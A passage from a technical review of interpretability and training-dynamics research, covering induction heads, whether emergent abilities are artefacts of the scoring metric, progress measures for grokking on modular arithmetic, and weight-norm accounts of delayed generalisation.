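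Still, the smeared-key models listed in the model details have only one or two layers. Smearing the keys also gives every head access to the preceding token, which may help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large rise in in-context learning, but leave open whether larger models also use other mechanisms.

### Removing heads

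The second intervention was ablation, removing one attention head from a trained model and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues did more than 50,000 ablations, covering the heads of the small models at snapshots throughout training. They first ran the model normally and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced the other heads to attend where they had before.

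Fixing the attention in this way separates the information a head passes on from its influence on where later heads attend. In a model without MLPs, it also makes the final prediction scores nearly a sum of the individual heads' contributions, so removing a head fairly measures its share. But the method understates the role of previous-token heads, because they contribute by directing the induction head's attention, and fixing the attention preserves that effect even when those heads are removed.

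In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers also compared how each ablation and the phase change affected losses on the 10,000 tokens. Removing an induction head shifted these losses in the opposite direction to the phase change, as if partly undoing it.

The weights of the two-layer model without MLPs support the same conclusion. Olsson and colleagues traced the matching and copying steps in them and found only one other plausible source of in-context learning, the simple copying heads mentioned earlier. One-layer models also have these heads, but their score does not rise in the same way.

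Some results fit this account less neatly. Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge or the context. If removing a head damages the model's use of general knowledge, the context can contribute more, so the score rises even though the model has become worse. They have no explanation for two other results. In the six-layer model without MLPs, removing one head that is not an induction head also resembled reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others.

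"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats its ablations of models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. An MLP may combine the outputs of several heads, so that no single head has a well-defined share. Two heads that do similar work can also make each other look less important, because removing one leaves the other in place. The paper reports no ablations for the full-scale models, partly because of the computation required. Larger models have more heads and each test takes longer, so the total computation grows faster than model size.

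### From copying to translation

Copying names and phrases is very different from translating a sentence or working out a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues connect the two by proposing that induction heads in large models match approximately. These heads find something earlier in the text that is similar to A, rather than A itself, and predict something similar to what followed it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes one such head in a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that corresponds to what should come next, even though the word order differs. On repeated random tokens, it places 85 percent of its attention where an induction head should. It promotes the attended token only weakly, with a copying score of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers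 guess that later layers have to process its output further.

Another head does something close to few-shot learning. The prompt contains lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number marks one of four categories: a month with an animal, a month with a fruit, a colour with an animal, or a colour with a fruit. At the end of each new line, the head places about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Evenly spread attention would place about 25 percent there, since the categories were chosen at random. The head often skips lines that share a word with the current one but belong to a different category.

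These examples show that one head can do both literal copying and more abstract matching. They provide little evidence of how common such heads are, because the researchers picked them for being interesting. The 40-layer model has 1,600 attention heads, and other kinds of heads could be responsible for most of its few-shot learning.

### How far the case extends to large models

Olsson and colleagues rate each of their six arguments separately for small and large models. They also distinguish the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it. Their ratings for the stronger claim are as follows, with a dash where an argument does not apply:

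| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and score rise together | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys shift the rise | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | strong | medium | – |
| Some induction heads do abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility only |
| The weights reveal the mechanism | weak | – | – |
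| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy only |

For the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the overall evidence as strong in both kinds of small model and medium in large ones. That seems fair, because a head that copies repeated phrases must help at least with texts that contain them.

For large models, the stronger claim rests mainly on the first row of the table, and that is where the snapshots are fewest. The last row offers some support, because models with two to forty layers all show about the same rise in the score and form induction heads in the same period. If a different mechanism took over at some size, one might expect a break in these measurements. But the score is poorly suited to detecting one, because it is nearly the same for models of very different ability. Olsson and colleagues see the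 common cause as the most serious alternative here too. A large model has many more heads to combine, so above a certain size the other combinations could together matter more than the induction heads.

The claim that in-context learning emerges suddenly depends less on this question than the claim that induction heads are its main cause. The in-context learning score rose within a limited stretch of training in every multi-layer model, and the detailed snapshots of the small models show the rise on a continuous metric. Even if other mechanisms produce most in-context learning in large models, the rise in the small ones would be no more gradual.

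None of the six arguments explains why the circuit forms when it does, or why it forms so quickly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined how the circuit's parts develop. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) deals with when the circuit forms.

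## The case that suddenness comes from the choice of metric

The best-known argument that sudden gains come from the choice of metric is an objection to the claim that language models acquire emergent abilities as model size increases.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Arithmetic was among the first examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported a significant jump in accuracy between the two largest versions. The largest, with 175 billion weights, got 80 percent of three-digit additions right. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci report 8 percent for the version with 13 billion weights and 1 percent for one with 6 billion.

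Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion weights and no major change in design. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have concluded that size did not help.

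In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later counted 67 emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and 51 in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams.

These jumps were puzzling because loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that even the loss on correct answers to arithmetic problems and a simple factual question fell smoothly. The factual question asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and only still larger ones got both right.

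Wei and colleagues noticed the same mismatch on six BIG-Bench tasks, where loss fell as small models got larger but accuracy stayed near chance. They acknowledged that requiring an exact match could make many small improvements look like a jump, but considered this an incomplete explanation. In many of their examples, the model only has to choose between options, so there is no long answer to get exactly right. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, loss at first fell for both the right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose, so a lower loss on the right answer did not always mean that a model was better at telling right from wrong.

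### From smooth loss to a late rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about metrics into a mathematical model with testable predictions. They start by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of weights N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that larger models have lower loss. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability is

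p = e^(−loss).

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, independently of the others. Two ways of scoring the answer then behave very differently:

- Exact match, which requires every token to be right, gives an accuracy of about p^L.
- Token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, averages about L(1 − p).

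For a five-token answer, the numbers work out as follows:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 nats | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 nats | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Every ten-point gain in p removes half an error, but its effect on exact-match accuracy depends heavily on the starting value of p. Between the second and third rows, each point of p adds about three times as much accuracy as between the first and second. Below the first row, accuracy barely rises, going from 0.03 percent at p = 0.2 to 1 percent at p = 0.4.

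The length of the answer also affects the curve. Because p^L equals e^(−L × loss), a five-token answer reaches a given accuracy when the loss per token is a fifth of what a one-token answer would need. Under a power law, cutting the loss to a fifth always requires multiplying model size by the same factor, which is 25 if α = −0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic. On a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve is therefore the one-token curve shifted to the right, with the same steepness. But over a fixed range of models, the shifted curve shows mostly its flat beginning, followed by a climb near the right-hand edge, which is how an emergent ability looks on a plot.

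Wei and colleagues' own table fits this pattern. Three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion weights, and the four- and five-digit versions emerge at 175 billion. In the AIhub interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda points out that the model predicts a sharp rise even for single-token answers.

Multiple-choice tests are usually scored with Multiple Choice Grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

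This only partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about multiple-choice tasks, because the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at similar model sizes. If the questions differ widely in difficulty, the average will rise gradually even under a harsh scoring rule.

### Small tests and missing sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues give two further reasons why a smooth improvement can look abrupt. One is that tests often contain too few questions to detect weak performance. Suppose a model has p = 0.25 on each of five digits. Its true accuracy is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent, nearly a hundred times what random digits would achieve. On a test of 100 questions, the chance that it gets none of them right is

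(1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.90.

With 100 questions, the researcher will record a score of zero nine times out of ten and may conclude that the model cannot add. The researcher would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one correct answer. But the answers to the 100 questions contain 500 digits, and the model gets about 125 of them right, so the researcher could easily detect the ability by counting correct digits.

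The other reason is that researchers have few large models to test. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the plot can show only a straight line between those two points, however gradual the true curve is.

### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

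Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument by having these four models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

The outputs were identical, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring, which makes this the cleanest of their experiments. How much we can learn about arithmetic from it depends on whether edit distance is a sensible measure of arithmetic ability. Berti and colleagues object that answering 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 counts as one small error, although the answer is wrong by 7,000. Miranda defends partial credit by comparing it to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry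 a one still earns some marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept exact match as the metric but generated more test questions. With the larger tests, every model in the family scored above chance on both tasks. An emergent ability is supposed to be absent in smaller models, but even the smallest model had some of it. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. Because these comparisons cover only four model sizes, they are better evidence for the general shape of the curves than for any exact formula.

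### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published results. They reasoned that emergence should appear under any reasonable metric if it were a property of the model and task, but should be concentrated in a few metrics if it came from the scoring.

To search BIG-Bench for jumps, they used a score that its creators had devised. For performance that rises with size, it is

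(highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring models).

In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The differences between successive scores are 5, 10 and 70, and the median of their squares is 100. The emergence score is the range, 85, divided by the square root of that median, 10, which gives 8.5. An even climb over the same range would score about 3.

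Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Since a high emergence score only suggests a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand as emergent. These involved only 4 of the 39 metrics, and Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

The 92 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If most BIG-Bench tasks use one of these two metrics as their main score, most claims of emergence would involve them whatever the cause. It would be more informative to compare the two metrics' share of emergent cases with their share of all tasks. Also, only about half of Wei's 137 examples come from BIG-Bench.

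The size of the benchmark is another problem for claims of emergence. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 possible combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million). Not every task uses every metric, but among so many curves, a few are likely to show a jump by chance.

BIG-Bench had published the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google models, which made a more direct test possible. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under Multiple Choice Grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared, although, as with GPT-3, the models' answers had not changed. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that the Brier score also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options.

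Wei and colleagues had tried different metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, and the jump appeared under all of them, including several that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues' appendix weakens this evidence by showing that a metric can give partial credit and still change abruptly. BLEU, a common translation metric, is calculated by finding the share of an answer's runs of one, two, three and four words that also occur in a reference answer, then multiplying the four shares together, so the score is zero if any share is zero. A three-word answer identical to the reference can therefore score zero, because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another partial-credit metric, changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only slightly.

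### Jumps made to order in vision networks

The third test took the opposite approach. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in image networks, so they tried to make abilities appear abruptly by changing only the metric.

They began with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Larger autoencoders reconstructed a standard set of small photographs with steadily lower error. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose squared error was below a cutoff c:

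Reconstruction_c = share of images with squared error < c.

With c set at values such as 0.003, networks below a certain size seemed unable to reconstruct images at all, and larger ones suddenly could. The curve resembled the one published for an emergent ability on a BIG-Bench task about the periodic table.

Two more experiments imitated exact-match scoring. Networks that classify handwritten digits improved gradually with size when each image counted separately, but their scores jumped when they had to classify every image in a group correctly to earn any credit. The same happened with transformers that learned to label handwritten characters from many alphabets.

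These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the usual measure shows steady improvement. We can't infer from them how often this has happened with language models, because the researchers chose each cutoff and group size to produce the effect. The rescored outputs of GPT-3 and LaMDA are better evidence on that question.

### How far the argument goes

The mathematical model assumes that tokens are independent and equally difficult, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. This assumption can greatly affect the predicted accuracy. Suppose that a model gets every digit right on half of the questions, and has a 0.6 chance of getting each digit right on the other half. Its average chance per digit is 0.8 and its expected number of errors is 1.0, the same as in the second row of the table above. But it gets (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or 54 percent, of the five-digit answers exactly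 right, compared with the 33 percent that the formula predicts. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ widely in exact-match accuracy, depending on whether their errors are spread out or concentrated in a few questions.

The model also assumes that loss falls smoothly. If the loss on a particular task drops abruptly at some size, a continuous score will show the drop too. General scaling laws allow for such a drop, because they describe average loss over large amounts of text, to which a single task contributes very little. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

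Schaeffer and colleagues became more cautious between versions of their paper. In a preprint from the spring of 2023, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both, they state that large language models may have genuine emergent abilities. The published paper won one of the two main awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*).

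Some of the publicity claimed more than the paper did. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for AI (HAI), Schaeffer said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That does not follow from smooth loss alone, because predicting when a model will succeed at a task also requires knowing how success depends on loss. For addition, p^L gives a rough answer, but most tasks have no comparable formula. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that smooth scores had not yet made the jumps predictable, and that for many tasks people want an exact answer.

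A program that adds correctly 3 percent of the time is useless, but one that is right 77 percent of the time may be worth having, even if its chance of getting each digit right has risen only from 0.5 to 0.95. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that this difference matters to users, but they argue that it need not come from an equally abrupt change in the model.

Their experiments all compare models of different sizes rather than following one model through training. Partly for this reason, they distinguish emergent abilities from grokking in an appendix. The formula for exact match would also apply across training steps, but only where the loss per token falls smoothly. In the division run that made grokking famous, validation loss rose for most of the plateau.

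## The case that steady hidden progress precedes the visible jump

A jump can appear even in a continuous metric. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, and the loss on unseen equations stayed high for thousands of steps before dropping suddenly. They argue that this abrupt change in behaviour was the last stage of a gradual process inside the network. They worked out how the finished network adds two numbers, then measured how much of that method was present earlier in training. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) had made a similar argument about a different task.

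Both groups rely on progress measures, which are quantities computed from a network's internals or outputs that change before the visible jump. Barak and colleagues also expect a progress measure to predict how long training will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues expect it to be causally linked to the jump and to change more smoothly than the network's behaviour.

### Addition on a circle

The main network was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay to do addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible equations. Every step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or pass over the data. The network fitted its training set early and generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

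Nanda and colleagues call the network's method the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Later work calls it the Clock, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes, because it treats numbers as positions on a circle. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times, where the whole number k is the frequency, so each step of the count is a turn of w = 2πk/113. The network works with the cosines and sines of these angles, which are the coordinates of points on the circle:

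1. It represents the inputs a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle, using two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),
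   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5, with k = 1, so that each step is 72°. The number 3 sits at 216° (cosine −0.81, sine −0.59) and 4 sits at 288° (cosine 0.31, sine −0.95). The identities give

cosine of the summed angle = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81
sine of the summed angle = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59.

These are the coordinates of 144°, which is the position of 2. The scores agree:

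| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

One frequency is enough to pick the correct answer from five candidates, but with 113 candidates, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost one full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The network added waves at five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their sum is much higher at the correct answer than anywhere else.

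The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong because Nanda and colleagues altered the network's outputs as well as inspecting its weights. A sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the output scores. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the outputs raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. Networks trained from four other random seeds used the same algorithm, but with different sets of three or four frequencies.

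### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They used a Fourier transform to write the output scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, then deleted some of the waves.

Restricted loss is the loss computed from only a constant and the waves at the key frequencies that the algorithm uses. It falls when the Fourier part of the network can produce correct answers by itself.

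Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after deleting the key frequencies and keeping everything else. A memorised solution should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting a few hardly damages it. Low excluded loss therefore means the network can still get its training answers from memory, while a rise means it has come to depend on the Fourier algorithm even for equations it had memorised.

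The two measures divide the main run into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Loss on unseen equations | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the network gradually shifts from a memorised solution to a Fourier-based one. Accuracy on unseen equations does not improve yet because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised solution adds noise to the output. Suppose the Fourier part adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, but the memorised part adds 8 points to a wrong one. The network answers wrongly, although its restricted version, which uses only the Fourier part, would be right.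 In the cleanup stage, weight decay removes the memorised part, and accuracy rises to the level the Fourier part could already support.

A control run supports this interpretation. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same network without weight decay, it never generalised and excluded loss did not rise, so a long run alone is not enough to raise excluded loss.

However, the curves suggest that the circuit was still unfinished when cleanup began. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bends where grokking begins. Two other internal measures changed sharply in the same stage, as the weights shrank faster and the network came to rely on fewer frequencies. The Fourier circuit grew gradually over 8,000 epochs, but training removed the memorised solution relatively quickly.

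Whether the internal change comes before or after the visible jump depends on which part of the network researchers measure. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions the network uses to represent its inputs. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, this rank took at least another 10,000 steps to settle after generalisation. Truong contrasts this with a Fourier-based measure by Sivasankar, which reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before the jump.

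### Growing weights at chance accuracy

Barak and colleagues studied a task on which knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy. Each example is a string of random bits, for instance 50 of them, and the label depends on whether three particular bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. The network has to discover which three, out of 19,600 possibilities. Suppose it has found two of them and bases its answers on those. The third bit flips the label half the time, so the network is right half the time, no better than guessing. Every other incorrect set of bits also gives 50% accuracy.

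In the main experiments, the networks saw fresh examples at every step, so they had no training set to memorise. Most of them stayed at chance accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. Training does not appear to have been a random search for the right bits, because a random search would sometimes succeed very early, and in a million trials no run finished much sooner than usual. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, and varied little when networks with the same starting weights were trained on different data.

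Mathematical analysis suggests that even at the start of training, the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. The difference is too small to affect accuracy, but it pushes the weights on the relevant bits in a consistent direction.

Barak and colleagues could follow this process exactly in an idealised network. It divides the bits, now written as +1 and −1, into groups with one relevant bit each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. Consider three groups of 100 bits, with every weight starting at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Because the three stay equal, their common value w satisfies

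dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t),

where t is the share of the total time that has passed. Within a group, the 99 irrelevant bits add up to a random number that is typically about 10 in size, and w has to compete with this noise. The resulting accuracy is approximately as follows:

| Time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 80% | 5 | 53% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
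| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 98% | 50 | about 100% |

By the halfway point the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has changed by only a fraction of a percentage point. Barak and colleagues prove that as the groups get larger, accuracy stays within one percentage point of chance for a greater share of the time.

The growth is continuous and always in the right direction, but it speeds up. The weight takes half the total time to go from 1 to 2, and only 5 percent to go from 10 to 20. Nanda and colleagues suggest that circuits in general may form this way, because each part becomes more useful as the others improve. If so, some of the suddenness comes from the internal growth itself, in addition to any added by the accuracy score.

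For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It showed that the weights moved gradually during the plateau, and it distinguished networks that were learning parity from networks training on pure noise. Researchers can compute it without knowing which input bits determine the label.

In two of the 15 main network designs, however, the error fell in a roughly straight line from the start, with no plateau. Both designs were fairly wide and used a polynomial in place of the usual activation function. The delay therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

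### Measures that depend on the solution

The most common objection to progress measures is that researchers usually find them in hindsight. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically analyse the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and then apply the measure to saved snapshots. Restricted loss follows this pattern because the key frequencies differ between seeds, and Nanda and colleagues identified them from trained networks.

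A partial solution for excluded loss is to compute it separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. The resulting curves were broadly similar. This removes the need to know the frequencies in advance, but it still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

Multiplication shows how much that assumption matters. Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime number, but earlier researchers who applied the usual Fourier transform found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this mixture came from the transform. The network turns multiplication into addition by representing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 2⁵, which equals 2. With a transform suited to powers, a few frequencies again stand out. With the ordinary transform,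 a researcher trying to define restricted loss would have found no small set of key frequencies to keep.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that different training settings can produce different circuits, even on addition. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found another kind of hidden progress, in which networks computed an algorithm's intermediate variables well before their loss dropped. But researchers have to know the algorithm to know which variables to look for.

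Nanda and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their work a proof of concept, describe their measures as specific to one task, and say they cannot predict when the jump will come. They hope that measures found in small networks will transfer to parts of larger ones, or that researchers will find measures that work on any task.

Researchers chose the frequencies for restricted loss at the end of training. This hindsight is a serious problem for forecasting but less so for explaining a finished run, because they computed the loss at epoch 5,000 from the network's outputs at epoch 5,000. If those outputs had contained no trace of the algorithm, choosing the right frequencies would not have created one. The measure still lacks a theory of why it tracks generalisation, a gap that *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) finds throughout this literature.

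### Measures that need no solution

Several measures from 2026 avoid the problem by tracking general signs of change. *ILDR* (2026) proposes a measure based on how clearly a network's internal representations separate examples with different answers.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses only training batches. Take two batches, A and B, and update the network first on A and then on B. Then go back and do the same in the opposite order. The commutator defect is

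(distance between the two resulting sets of weights) / (size of the step on A × size of the step on B).

If the gradients did not depend on the network's current weights, the order of the two batches would make no difference and the defect would be zero. A large defect means a step on one batch changes what the network would learn from the other.

Xu measured the defect on two tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before generalisation in all 15 of the bracket runs that grokked, and in all 11 of the command runs that both grokked and had a detectable rise. Amplifying the effect brought generalisation forward by about 32 percent on commands and 50 percent on brackets, which suggests a causal link, although it did nothing on modular arithmetic.

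However, at low learning rates, the defect rose when 90 to 97 percent of the time to generalisation remained. A signal this early may mark the start of the plateau but provide little information about progress along it.

Some signals are not specific to generalisation. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests a statistic on the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues used. The statistic rises as validation accuracy improves, but it also varies in a control run whose validation accuracy stays low.

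### A plateau with little visible growth

The hardest case for this view comes from *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026). The main task was to decide whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). Lin and Wang knew the correct rule, so they could build a version of restricted loss for it, which they applied to four runs with long plateaus.

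Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Measures modelled on those of Barak and colleagues also gave no early sign of the jump. The total movement of the weights levelled off early in training, and the pattern for the full rule appeared in the last hidden layer only around the time of the jump.

These measures test for the completed rule, so they could have missed its parts. For example, the network might have been learning to tell whether each number is even before it could combine the two results. But on this task, the rule did not build up in the network's output the way the Fourier algorithm did.

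Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the network. Starting from thousands of points along the plateau, they raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, by at most 5 percent in this task, then restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, these changes had no consistent effect on the timing. Later, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90 percent, when accuracy was still at chance.

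The test requires no knowledge of the rule, but it does require training every altered copy until it generalises, so nobody could use it to predict the jump in the run being tested. Lin and Wang selected their 30 main runs for having a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 105 of 1,000 candidates met their criteria, so the result may not describe typical training on this task. But the same ordering appeared in 16 modular addition runs that they did not select this way.

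The response to weight decay is also a different kind of progress from the growth of a circuit. It shows that the network had reached a state in which weight decay controlled how quickly it generalised, but not that the network had already learned any part of the rule.

### Gradual causes and abrupt behaviour

Even a perfect progress measure would not make the change in behaviour gradual. At epoch 9,000, the addition network still fails on most unseen equations. A low restricted loss does not make its answers correct, because that loss is measured on an edited version of the network.

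Nanda and colleagues call grokking a phase change themselves, but they argue that its cause is gradual. This matters because a gradual cause can in principle be measured before its effect appears. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more broadly that surprising jumps should lead researchers to look for measures of the "true, steady, underlying improvement". This advice was productive for modular addition, but it is less safe to assume that steady improvement underlies every jump, because an internal change can come first and still be abrupt.

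Barez and colleagues studied language models that learn by filling in missing words. Attention patterns that follow the grammar of a sentence formed before the models improved on a grammar test, but they formed during a sharp drop in loss. In another study, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau, and rapid improvement followed. Only the second case resembles the hidden build-up that Nanda and colleagues found.

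## Why generalisation comes so long after memorisation

Measures of hidden progress can show what a network is doing during a plateau, but they don't explain why the plateau is short in one run and a million steps long in another. Researchers have lengthened, shortened and removed the delay by changing particular choices, such as the size of the starting weights, the training rule and the way the inputs are written, so it is not an inevitable part of how networks learn general rules. They disagree about which mechanism causes the delay.

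Any explanation can be tested against Power and colleagues' division network, which eventually generalised without weight decay. An explanation that relies on weight decay cannot account for this result on its own.

### The size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of the weights, which they measure by the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They held the norm at each of several values, trained the network as well as possible at that value, and recorded its loss on training and test examples.

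The training loss, plotted against the norm of the weights, is shaped like an L. It is high when the weights are very small, then falls to almost zero and stays there as the weights grow. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest values in a middle band. When the norm is above that band, a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training loss is flat there, so only weight decay pulls the weights towards the middle band. On this account, the delay before generalisation is the time the weights take to reach that band.

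The travel time is easy to estimate if nothing but weight decay acts on the weights. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the norm after t steps is

starting norm × e^(−ηλt).

For modular addition, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. At these settings, shrinking the weights tenfold takes about 2,300 steps (ln 10 / 0.001), and halving them takes about 700. With a weight decay of 0.1, the tenfold reduction would take about 23,000 steps.

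The explanation therefore predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to weight decay. On modular addition, Liu and colleagues found this relationship across roughly two orders of magnitude. On images of handwritten digits, it held for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1. Below that, the network generalised sooner than predicted, perhaps because training itself tends towards simpler solutions.

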